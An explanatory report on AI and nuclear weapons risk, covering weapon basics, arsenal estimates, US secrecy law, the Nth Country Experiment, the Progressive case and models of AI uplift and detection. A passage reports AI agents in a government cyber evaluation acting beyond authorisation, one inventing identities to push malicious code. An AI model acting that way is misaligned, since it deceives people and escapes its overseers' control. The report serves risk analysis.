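# Nuclear Weapons and AI: The Misuse Risk When AI Systems Hold Bomb Designs or Launch Controls

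## What a nuclear weapon needs, and where AI could come in

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from the nuclei of atoms, while an ordinary explosive gets it from chemical reactions. Nine states have nuclear weapons. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that holds design knowledge could help someone who has no weapon to build one. A system connected to the equipment that authorises, arms and fires nuclear weapons could let someone use one that a state has already built, and the software's own errors could also affect that weapon.

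### Fission bombs and hydrogen bombs

A fission weapon releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus usually breaks in two, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. In a small lump, most of those neutrons escape and the process dies out. In a larger or denser lump, more than one neutron from each fission splits another nucleus, so the number of fissions grows geometrically. If each fission causes k more, there are kⁿ fissions after n generations. With k at 2, about eighty doublings are enough to split every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium, which would yield about as much energy as 17,000 to 20,000 tonnes of TNT. The weapon keeps its material in a state that cannot sustain this chain reaction until the moment of use, when conventional explosives force it into one that can.

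A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which in practice means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, so a producer has to raise the share of uranium-235 through a slow industrial process. Plutonium is extremely rare in nature, but reactors produce it, and chemical plants separate it from the spent fuel.

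A hydrogen, or thermonuclear, weapon gets much of its power from the opposite process, fusion, in which light nuclei (heavy forms of hydrogen) join together. Nuclei carry positive charge and repel one another, so they fuse in quantity only at temperatures of tens of millions of degrees and under enormous compression. In every publicly known hydrogen bomb, a fission bomb called the "primary" creates those conditions by exploding first, and its energy compresses and ignites a separate "secondary". Fission bombs become impractical beyond some hundreds of kilotons (thousands of tonnes of TNT), but adding a fusion stage removes that limit. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 yielded about 15 kilotons, and the largest hydrogen bomb ever tested, a Soviet device of 1961, yielded about 50,000.

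Nobody can build a hydrogen bomb without first having a working fission bomb, so the difficulties a beginner faces are those of building a fission bomb.

### What a new builder needs

A newcomer to nuclear weapons needs fissile material, a workable design, skilled people, facilities and a means of delivery. The material is usually the hardest to get and the easiest for outsiders to track, so analysts who estimate the size of secret arsenals start from how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium a state has probably produced.

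Building a nuclear arsenal takes more than fissile material. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running count now updated for 2026, estimates that North Korea has produced enough material for at least 90 warheads but has assembled only about 60. It also estimates that Israel has made enough plutonium for 100 to 200 warheads and probably has around 90, a figure based partly on how many aircraft and missiles Israel has to carry them.

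The design specifies what to make and how the parts must work together. Building it takes people who can cast, machine and handle dangerous metals, work with explosives, and measure whether a component test has succeeded. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and pass on in person, and which documents do not fully convey. These people need facilities, meaning buildings, machine tools and instruments, as well as plants to produce the material if the builder cannot get it elsewhere. A missile, aircraft or vehicle can deliver the weapon, but a missile requires a much smaller and sturdier one than a truck does.

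Software can write and explain, so it most directly affects the design and the skills that can be taught in words, but it cannot produce plutonium.

### What it takes to misuse an existing weapon

Someone who wants to use a weapon that a state has already built can skip those five requirements but faces four others: access, authorisation, arming and firing. Access may be physical, to the warhead or its launcher, or electronic, through a network that carries orders. Authorisation is a valid order from someone entitled to give it, or an imitation good enough to convince the crew. Arming takes the weapon from its safe condition to one in which it can explode. Some weapons have a permissive action link (PAL), a built-in lock that prevents arming until someone enters the right code. Firing sends the weapon towards its target and detonates it.

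Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of people, sensors, networks and procedures that carries warnings up to the leadership and launch orders down to the crews. Access to part of NC3, such as its maintenance reports, would not by itself let an intruder issue an order that a crew would obey.

How close a warhead is to use depends on where it is held. Nine states held an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, available for use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement.

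| State | Deployed | Stored | Retired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | – | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 80 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | – | 225 |
| India | 12 | 178 | – | 190 |
| Pakistan | – | 170 | – | 170 |
| Israel | – | 90 | – | 90 |
| North Korea | – | 60 | – | 60 |
| All nine | 4,012 | 5,733 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

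*Estimates for January 2026 from Kristensen and Korda. A dash means none, a negligible number or no figure.*

"Deployed" here means on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads were on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. These warheads need no further physical preparation, and the remaining barriers to their use are the order, the codes and the crew. A stored warhead would still need work before anyone could use it, such as fitting certain components and loading it on to a launcher. Pakistan is thought to store all its warheads separately from their missiles, and China is thought to store most of its warheads this way.

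The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded in 1945 by scientists from the wartime bomb project, publishes the same total of 12,187, but Kristensen and Korda lead both counts, so the match is not independent confirmation. Its figure of 3,912 deployed warheads is lower than SIPRI's only because it leaves out about 100 shorter-range American bombs in Europe. All these numbers are uncertain, and the uncertainty is growing. The New START treaty, under which Russia and the United States had declared their long-range deployments, expired in February 2026 without a successor. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) records that France decided in March to stop publishing the size of its arsenal. Israel does not acknowledge having one. The long-term trend is still downward from a 1986 peak that Kristensen and colleagues put at about 70,300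 warheads, but stockpiles of usable warheads have begun to rise again.

### Language models, weights, classifiers and agents

Most of the AI systems at issue are language models, which developers train on large amounts of text to produce text, including answers, plans and computer code. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training text well. What the model learns about physics or history is spread across those weights, so there is no separate file on bombs that an engineer could delete.

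Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send questions over the internet. Others release open-weight models, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as models whose parameters anyone on the internet can download. A developer that keeps its weights can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. After a release, the developer can do none of this for the downloaded copies and cannot recall them.

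A common safeguard on hosted models is a classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories such as concerning or harmless. It usually runs alongside the language model and checks its inputs and outputs, so someone running a private copy of the model can leave the classifier off.

An AI agent is a language model with tools and permission to take a series of actions towards a goal. The model writes an instruction, such as a search or a command to another program. The surrounding software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model then writes the next instruction. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) lists data storage, links to outside software and planning methods as the usual additions. The Singapore definition also requires that the system work with little or no human oversight. For weapons, the tools matter most. A person still has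 to act on bad advice from a model without tools, but a model with the right tools can send a message or change a setting without anyone stepping in.

### Three places where a model might sit

Textbooks, histories and declassified papers contain a good deal about nuclear weapons, and a public AI model trained on much of the internet will have absorbed some of it. The developer did not need secret documents, the most sensitive of which US law classifies separately as Restricted Data. Almost anyone can question the model. The worry is uplift, the added chance of success that a tool gives a person compared with working without it. A model might gather scattered material, explain it at the reader's level and correct mistakes. The user would still need everything else required to build a weapon.

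**A model inside a weapons laboratory.** US nuclear weapons laboratories work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the country's warheads. A model there could have access to classified designs and serve cleared staff on a closed network. It would have far fewer users than a public chatbot but could reveal far more, since the designs are real and tested. A disloyal employee might use it to find and summarise documents faster than by hand. A thief might steal the weights of a model trained on secret data, or an AI agent might copy a file somewhere it should not be. Anyone who obtained a design in these ways would still need fissile material to build a weapon.

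**A model connected to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3)** could contribute to a nuclear launch without anyone building a weapon or the model knowing how a bomb works. The risk depends on what the model can read, what it can change, and who relies on its output. A system that drafts options for a president in a crisis is much closer to a launch decision than one that predicts when a radio will fail. Even if it cannot send orders, a false summary can lead the president to give a valid launch order for a bad reason.

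In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 60 specialists to discuss nuclear uses of AI. According to its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), they sorted these uses into eight groups: research and development, situation monitoring, decision-making, planning, communications, maintenance, force management and force direction. Force direction ranges from more resilient communications to fully automated launch authority. The participants rated research uses as less risky and decision support as potentially extreme in risk, because it could automate the path to a catastrophe. This ranking reflects the danger of an unwanted war, not how attractive a laboratory model would be to a spy. They also agreed that AI is already in parts of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In the United States, existing early-warning systems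 use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches (Agahi, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, 2026).

### Misuse, and AI acting outside its instructions

Harm can come from a person who misuses an AI system, or from a system that does something nobody with authority told it to do. *The Shadow Self* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, offers a notation that helps separate the two. An agent is a function f that maps a scenario s to an action, where s consists of a context x, a request q and a set of tools t. A is the set of all possible actions, and A₊ is the subset in line with human ethical norms. Loss of control means that f(s) is in A but outside A₊. A scenario is malicious if any of its three parts carries malicious intent, as with a deceptive context, a hostile request or an unsafe tool. Loss of control is defined only by the action, so the same forbidden action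 can result from a malicious scenario or a benign one.

For nuclear equipment, it is more practical to judge an AI system's actions by whether they were authorised than by whether they were ethical. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article on defence systems in Eurasia Review, defines loss of control as the point when accountable people can no longer prevent, interrupt or contain consequential actions outside a system's authorised scope in the time available. This test doesn't require proof that the machine "intended" anything.

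The article also describes a cyber-security evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, which ran its test 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents did things on the live internet that the testers had not authorised. In one case, an agent invented identities to win approval for malicious code it wanted to add to a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected the code. The testers had deliberately switched on internet access, and the developers' cyber classifiers were off. The institute stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers, and found no resulting harm. The evaluation involved no nuclear system, and its rate of 10 in 122 cannot be applied to other settings, but it is evidence that overstepping is not a purely theoretical concern.

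Misuse is the main problem with a chatbot that only answers questions about physics. Once an AI system can reach controls, its own errors matter too, and a defence against one problem may do little about the other. Background checks and passwords keep impostors out, but they do not restrain an agent that makes an error after a vetted officer has properly switched it on. An insider could also give a criminal order to a system that has been carefully tested for errors and works reliably.

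There is no public evidence that any state has given an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons. According to Kristensen and Korda, analysts work on the assumption that AI in NC3 mainly does support work, such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and stays out of launch authority, targeting and crisis decision support. These analysts are outside some of the most secret systems that governments run. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects statements in favour of human control from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states and has no entry for Israel or North Korea. A human "in the loop" must make a decision before the machine can complete the action, while a human "on the loop" can stop a machine that would otherwise go ahead alone. The nuclear-armed states have not agreed on how either idea applies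 to the software that selects what the human sees first.

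## How bomb designs have been kept secret

To stop bomb designs from spreading, governments try to define by law which facts are secret, decide who may see them, and imprison people who pass them on without permission. Physicists began keeping such secrets before any government asked them to. In early 1940 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard started withholding results that he feared Germany could use. Probably the most important withheld paper showed that graphite, a form of carbon, would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Secrecy removed one way for them to discover their mistake, though it did not cause it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how US law might restrict AI research, quotes an account of this episode from a history of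 classification published by Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

### Restricted Data and the "born secret" doctrine

Officials whose authority comes from the president classify most US secrets. They judge that releasing a document would harm national security, and mark it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Congress set up a separate system for nuclear weapons information after the Second World War.

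Wellerstein (2022), in *Can Trump Just Declare Nuclear Secrets Unclassified?*, traces that system to a dispute between scientists and soldiers. Manhattan Project scientists argued that there was "no secret" to protect, because the discovery of fission had already been published and any well-funded laboratory could work out the rest. They persuaded a Senate committee to draft a bill with almost no secrecy in it. Then General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, leaked news of a minor Soviet spy ring in Canada to the press, and the committee replaced the bill's section on the "dissemination" of information with one on "control". The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) still lists encouraging scientific progress as a purpose of that control.

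The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the category of Restricted Data, which the Department of Energy (DOE) now manages. DOE's *Restricted Data*, an entry among its directives, gives the definition as Congress revised it in 1954. The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of "special nuclear material" (the legal term for fissile material), and on the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes data the government has declassified. The 1946 definition did not include the word "design."

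This definition depends only on what the information is about, not on who wrote it down or whether that person has ever worked for the government. Lawyers and historians therefore call Restricted Data "born secret", because it is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. As Wellerstein explains, a DOE reviewer finds the Restricted Data already in a document rather than making the document secret. Congress chose this arrangement to limit officials' power. It made the category as broad as it could at the start, then allowed the Atomic Energy Commission, DOE's predecessor, to shrink it but never to enlarge it.

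On this reading, a private citizen who sketched a working bomb at home would be holding a government secret. Passing the design on is a crime if the person intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or has reason to believe the data will be used that way. The penalties are fines and prison, and until 1969 they included death.

Only people with the right clearance may see Restricted Data. The 1954 revision of the Atomic Energy Act let private companies see some of it to build a nuclear power industry. DOE's rule on their permits, *10 CFR 725.6* (1976), excludes anything on the design, manufacture or use of weapons. DOE declassifies Restricted Data when it finds that publication would pose no "undue risk" to the common defence and security, the test set in the US Code section *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*. If DOE and the Department of Defense disagree,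 the president decides.

The government has used the born-secret rule mainly to persuade journalists, academics and companies to keep quiet. It has used the Espionage Act of 1917 to convict spies, including Julius and Ethel Rosenberg.

### The Nth Country Experiment

Manhattan Project scientists had predicted that secrecy would fail because other people could rediscover the same physics. In the 1960s, a US weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, tested that prediction. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) describes the question as whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons could design one using only unclassified technology. The experiment was named after the "Nth country", analysts' term at the time for whichever state might next acquire the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes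 declassified documents, has collected the project records the government will release.

Two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, began work in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists could use published literature, the laboratory's computers and other unclassified technical help. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint through a facial expression. Nobody would show them any secrets, but they needed security clearances because whatever they designed would be Restricted Data as soon as they wrote it down.

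The work took three years instead of the one the managers expected. The team delivered a final draft in December 1966, and in April 1967 the design went through a "hypothetical test", in which nobody built or exploded anything. James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the laboratory's report, later told Dobson that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. It was too big for a missile, but an aircraft or a truck could have carried it. A State Department notice of the time described the result as a "workable" design by three physicists working part-time.

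This is strong evidence that people like these can design a fission weapon without secret documents. When an official asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. Livermore selected its staff strictly, and he placed the three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also had a weapons laboratory's computers and its library of unclassified reports. Most importantly, they did not know whether their design would work until experienced designers told them. A government with no weapons programme would have no such designers to ask, so it would have to trust its own calculations or carry out a test.

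The experiment also ended with a design on paper. An appendix to the report estimated that most of the money the Nth country would need next would go on producing plutonium. The reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million at 1960s prices and about $10 million a year to run, and would employ several hundred people. The country would also need explosives plants, workshops and a bunker for measuring test results. The experiment's finding applies only to fission weapons. The team thought its own design credible without a test, but saw "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing".

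A real programme might go faster in some respects. The team chose the more difficult of the two types of bomb used in 1945, partly because it was the more interesting problem. Two Livermore critics, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, pointed out that a government might care more about quick results than about interesting physics. The team's three years are therefore a poor guide to how long a state would take, which could be more or less.

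### Knowledge that documents do not hold

Frank told his audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about the atomic bomb, but that most technical people would think it much harder to transfer understanding. He was disputing a belief, common after the war, that a few stolen pages could give another country the bomb.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, based a full argument on this point, using the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the distinction they rely on, between tacit and explicit knowledge. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols, so they can store and copy it.

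In an article for The Independent, the two researchers used Los Alamos, the wartime design laboratory, as their example. The project's physicists expected producing the plutonium or enriched uranium to be the hard part. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, many of them on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

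MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from this that if weapons design stopped everywhere and the designers retired without training successors, the skill would disappear even though the documents survived. Nuclear weapons would then be "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense, and anyone who wanted them back would have to work much of the design out again. Ritchie (2023) builds on this idea in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counting the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

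The Nth Country Experiment is evidence that bomb design is possible without an apprenticeship, since nobody at Livermore taught the three physicists how to do it. It is much weaker evidence about manufacture, because the team never had to cast a metal part or find out why a component had failed. Even their design work drew on years of supervised training in physics, which also passes on some tacit knowledge.

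The experimenters listed two advantages they had over the scientists of Los Alamos: they knew that a bomb was possible, and they could read the large technical literature that had appeared since 1945. Anyone reinventing the bomb after the last generation of designers had died would have the same advantages. The tacit-knowledge argument is therefore more convincing as a claim that reinvention would be slow and expensive than as a claim that the bomb could be lost for good.

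How much a leaked design helps depends on what else its holder has. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Dennis writes that a state needs the material, skilled people, plants and institutions able to manage a very large construction project. A state that has most of these could use a leaked design to avoid mistakes, while a small group with none of them would still have nearly all of the work to do. But Selden, who went on to a career in weapons development, thought decades later that a terrorist group could build a weapon if its members were "really technically savvy" and had "a lot of resources".

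### The *Progressive* case

The US government has defended the born-secret rule in court against a private author only once. In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, sent DOE a draft article on how hydrogen bombs work and asked officials to check its accuracy. Its author, Howard Morland, was a freelance writer and anti-war activist. DOE replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued to stop publication.

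Morland had no clearance and said all his information came from unclassified sources. The government conceded that some of it was public but argued that explaining certain concepts together for the first time was dangerous.

On 26 March 1979, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction against publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. He believed it was the first injunction of its kind against a publication in US history. He thought the article might help a medium-sized nation move faster by showing it which paths were dead ends, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large and sophisticated industry. To show how one missing idea can slow progress, he described French physicists in the late 1930s who left a basic feature of the chain reaction out of their equations, an omission that no nuclear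 physicist noticed for about a year.

Warren decided the case on what he called the "disparity of risk". A later court could correct the error if he wrongly silenced the magazine, but wrongly allowing publication might lead to a thermonuclear war, which nobody could undo. This reasoning gives too little weight to probability. Almost any restriction looks justified if a judge compares its certain but limited harm with an unlimited one, without asking how likely a magazine article is to cause the unlimited harm.

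The defendants soon returned with evidence that the government had declassified two secret weapons reports by mistake and left them on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. One report contained all three concepts that the government had called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb. In his second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (June 1979), Warren held that this kind of error did not put the reports in the public domain. He could not tell whether any foreign scientist or agent had read them, and he left the injunction in place.

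The government's case collapsed for other reasons, according to *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, an entry in the First Amendment encyclopedia of Middle Tennessee State University (MTSU). Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator and listed published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy (DOE) classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, described the secret in a letter to another senator, and a newspaper printed that too. The government dropped the case, the appeals court lifted the injunction without deciding whether it had been lawful, and Morland's article appeared in November 1979.

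Wellerstein adds that the government accidentally released a considerable amount of classified information during the proceedings. Many people had speculated in print about hydrogen bombs, but the government sued over Morland's version, which gave readers a reason to believe his. It is now the version that usually comes up when somebody looks for a diagram.

### Classification by compilation

The government's argument about concepts "in conjunction" is an example of classification by compilation, the idea that individually harmless facts can become secret when combined. Selecting which facts to include adds information, even if each fact is already public. Suppose the open literature contains twenty plausible ideas about how a device works, and the real device uses three of them. There are 1,140 ways to choose three ideas from twenty, and a reliable article that names the right three spares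 its readers from having to search through those combinations.

The reliability of published information matters as much as its content. Warren distinguished Morland's detailed account from newspaper stories that mentioned one of the same concepts as a guess. He cited an earlier appeals court ruling that readers treat a rumour differently from a statement by an official in a position to know. On this view, a secret can remain partly protected after it appears in print, as long as nobody with authority confirms it.

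DOE still applies the principle to the Nth Country Experiment. Its reviewers have disclosed that the physicists succeeded using only public sources, but have blacked out the whole bibliography, even though every item on it was an unclassified publication. From the full list, a reader could learn which of thousands of publications were useful to people who produced a working design.

Compilation also makes things difficult for authors. Somebody who reads only public material can't easily tell when a set of notes has become a secret, and an official who points to the dangerous paragraph confirms it. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, worked out a bomb design on paper from public information to show that plutonium needed better protection. Zhang and Henderson report in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the government classified his work. Experienced weapons designers judged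 that the Livermore design would have worked, but Zhang and Henderson report no such verdict on Phillips's design, so it is weaker evidence that a newcomer can design a working bomb.

### Does the law cover text that an AI system writes?

A language model can gather and combine public material much faster than Morland or Phillips could. Zhang and Henderson of Princeton argue that existing law may well apply to what it puts together. The definition of Restricted Data has no exception for machines, and the court that granted the *Progressive* injunction treated a synthesis of largely public facts as secret. They see a "high chance" that a model that produced bomb-making instructions would count as communicating Restricted Data, even if it had learned only from public sources.

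A model's legal status may depend on whether it is hosted or open-weight. If a company can filter what its hosted model produces, perhaps only the dangerous outputs are Restricted Data. If a company publishes the weights and anyone can retrieve the information from them, the weights themselves might be "born secret", meaning classified from the moment training put the information there, even if the developer didn't notice.

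The criminal provision requires intent or "reason to believe" that the data will be used to harm the United States or help a foreign nation. A developer could say it had neither. Zhang and Henderson reply that Warren more or less assumed the publisher's state of mind once he had decided the article was harmful. They add that AI companies have publicly warned about the nuclear risks of their own products. If courts accepted those warnings as proof, companies would have a reason to test less and to keep quiet about their findings.

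DOE's regulations make the born-secret rule less automatic than its name suggests. Under *§ 1045.90*, the department may classify privately generated information as Restricted Data only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy decides to do so in writing. DOE must then issue a public notice, which need not give any details. Elsewhere, the regulations bar both officials from delegating the decision. This procedure suits an occasional article or invention. It is hard to see how two people could apply it to a service that writes millions of answers a day, although they could in principle make one decision about a set of model weights.

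The constitutional objection is more serious. US courts presume that a court order forbidding publication in advance, called a "prior restraint", violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Mark and Scher explain that to get such an order, the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Wellerstein thinks such a threat is harder to show for bomb designs than it may seem, because many uncertain steps lie between a private person's drawing and an explosion. He reports that when the government dropped the *Progressive* case, the appeals judges seemed to be leaning towards the view that the born-secret rule might be unconstitutional.

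Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people use a language model to create, but probably not the model's weights. If they are right, the government could more easily stop a company from releasing a dangerous model than stop a person from publishing what the model wrote.

A single trial judge issued the *Progressive* injunction, which does not bind other courts, and no appeals court ruled on it. No court has decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional when the government applies it to private citizens, or whether weights can be Restricted Data. Nor has a court decided who "communicates" a secret that a model assembles in reply to a question: the company that trained it, the person who asked, or both. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a similar gap in export law, where officials have focused on chips and weights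 and done little about outputs.

DOE could settle some practical questions without waiting for a lawsuit. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds for when a model raises a born-secret problem. They also want smaller developers to have a clear way to get their models evaluated, since informal conversations with officials work only for a handful of large companies. They doubt that restricting information will remain the right tool if ordinary people can use models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, and suggest that governments may have to rely more on controlling later steps in building a weapon.

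## What a public AI model could add for someone seeking a bomb

The uplift from an AI model, like that from a leaked design, depends on what the would-be builder already has. A government with plutonium but few trained designers might save years of work.

### Where a model could help

The most obvious way a model could help is by gathering scattered literature. It can search, translate and compare thousands of publications, which the physicists of the Nth Country Experiment had to do by hand. It may pick the wrong ideas, so the reader still has to check them. Reading also can't supply fissile material, without which no one can build a bomb.

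Tutoring goes further, since a student can ask why a step works and get an answer at the right level. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) think that language models trained on papers, simulation data and technical manuals may guide less experienced staff through making a weapon, which would make tacit knowledge less of a barrier. They did not test this on anyone, and a written explanation is a poor substitute for practice with a dangerous metal. The student would also need some of that metal to practise on, so lack of material blocks this route too.

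A model can also check calculations or write simulation code, which might spare a builder some mistakes and experiments, but its own errors can be hard to spot. In the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, a language model from the AI developer Anthropic, chemistry experts who probed the model for dangerous help reported arithmetic errors that had to be caught by hand. The model presented figures with the same confidence whether it had found, estimated or invented them, and the experts could tell which only by redoing the calculations. A beginner would struggle to do that, and would still need fissile material even if every calculation were correct.

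Replacing scarce specialists would be worth more, especially to a state. Anthropic ran a 16-hour planning exercise in which six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, designed a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with plant-disease specialists. Independent graders estimated that plans like these would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. This is evidence that a model can replace specialist knowledge in planning, but there were only six teams, and none had to make its plan work in a field. The result also may not apply to bomb design, because biologists publish most of what they know and much of what weapons designers know is classified.

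For a state, this route also starts to affect the difficulty of obtaining fissile material, because specialists run the plants that produce it. Allison and Herzog expect models to help with decisions about enrichment, reactors and the processing of spent fuel. AI might shorten the work, but a state would still have to build the plants, supply them with uranium and keep them running.

A model could also help a government conceal a weapons programme by planning purchases that attract little attention or working out what outside analysts would notice. Allison and Herzog borrow three terms for how states approach the bomb. A state that "hedges" builds up a legal civilian programme that it could later turn to weapons, one that "hides" pursues weapons in secret, and one that "sprints" openly races to build them. Better concealment makes hiding more attractive. Material remains an obstacle because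 a good cover story may explain large plants and their emissions but cannot remove them.

### A barrier that does not depend on secrecy

Anyone who has a bomb design can easily copy it, but each kilogram of fissile material has to come from an industrial plant. Controls on material would therefore still work even if every physics textbook contained a complete design.

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian nuclear sites. Inspectors visit periodically, seal equipment and containers, install cameras and review operating records. Other governments also collect satellite pictures and intercepted communications, which they often share with the agency. According to Allison and Herzog, inspectors aim for about a 90 per cent chance of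 detecting a significant diversion of material.

These controls focus on the production of nuclear material because the later work is hard to see. Enriching uranium or separating plutonium takes large plants or gives off traces that instruments can detect, whereas a team can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory. Once a state has material that nobody else knows about, outsiders have lost their best chance of noticing the programme.

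Inspections have a mixed record. They largely missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, which came to light in 1991, because inspectors were checking the sites Iraq had declared. An agreement called the Additional Protocol later gave the IAEA wider powers, but only in states that accept it. Inspections of civilian sites also don't protect the military stocks of nuclear-armed states, which rely on guards, locks and accurate records to prevent theft. A terrorist group could hardly build an enrichment plant unnoticed, so it would need those protections to fail or a government to hand over material.

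### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented, and only the arithmetic matters. Suppose a group has a 1 per cent chance of getting enough fissile material, a 30 per cent chance of producing a working design, and a 10 per cent chance of building and delivering the weapon undetected. If these chances are independent, the chance of success is their product:

0.01 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.0003, or 0.03 per cent.

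A model that raises the chance of a working design from 30 to 90 per cent raises the group's overall chance of success to 0.09 per cent. Even a perfect design would raise the overall chance to only 0.1 per cent, about 3.3 times what it was without help (1 ÷ 0.30). Help that improved only the chance of getting material could multiply the overall chance by up to 100.

| | Design chance 30% | Design chance 90% | Design chance 100% |
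|---|---|---|---|
| Group with a 1% chance of getting material | 0.03% | 0.09% | 0.1% |
| State that already has material | 3% | 9% | 10% |

*Invented figures for the overall chance of success.*

The same help multiplies the chance of success by the same factor for a state that already has material, but the state's chance rises by 6 percentage points, compared with 0.06 percentage points for the group.

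In reality, the chance of getting fissile material and the chance of producing a working design are not independent. Those who can get the material are mostly governments with engineers and laboratories, and they may already have a good chance of producing a design. Suppose the 1 per cent chance of getting material is an average over a hundred groups, one of which is certain to have it while the other 99 have no chance. If that one group already has a 90 per cent chance of a working design, perfect design help raises the overall chance by only about a ninth. In this case, simply multiplying the two average chances exaggerates what the model adds.

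Other connections work in the opposite direction. One model may help with several steps at once. If it raised the design chance to 90 per cent and also doubled the chance of building and delivering the bomb undetected, the result would rise sixfold, and the limit of 3.3 would no longer apply. Faster design work also gives an intelligence service less time to notice. The product is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so if access to a helpful model leads three times as many similar groups to try, the expected number of successes triples even if each attempt's chance of success stays the same.

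### Concealment against detection

Allison and Herzog, writing in the journal *Risk Analysis*, built a formal model of attempts and detection. They give one score, P, to the technology that helps a state build a weapon secretly, and another, D, to the technology that helps others find out. The difference is their Relative Advantage Index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P starts at 20 and D at 50, on scales with no units, so detection begins 30 points ahead. P then rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, driven by commercial demand for general-purpose technology. D rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve detection after a crisis. The chance of detecting a secret programme at any moment is

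Pr(detection) = 0.10 + 0.90 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI)),

which never falls below 10 per cent. The authors assume 0.05 secret attempts a year worldwide, on the reasoning that about ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5 per cent chance of starting one. They multiply that rate by the chance of escaping detection and add up the result over ten years. This gives R, the expected number of undetected attempts, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−R).

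The model was run at three speeds of AI progress. P initially doubles about every three years under "Limited AI", every 25 months under "Disruptive AI" and every seven months under "Transformative AI". Detection gets either two ordinary upgrades, worth 5 and 4 points, or a "moonshot" of three upgrades, worth 12, 10 and 10. The moonshot also makes the chance of detection respond more sharply to the gap. Some runs also include opportunism, meaning that more states try once concealment is far ahead, at up to four times the usual rate.

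| AI progress | Ordinary detection | Moonshot detection | Ordinary, with opportunism | Moonshot, with opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| Disruptive | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

*Chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years, from Allison and Herzog.*

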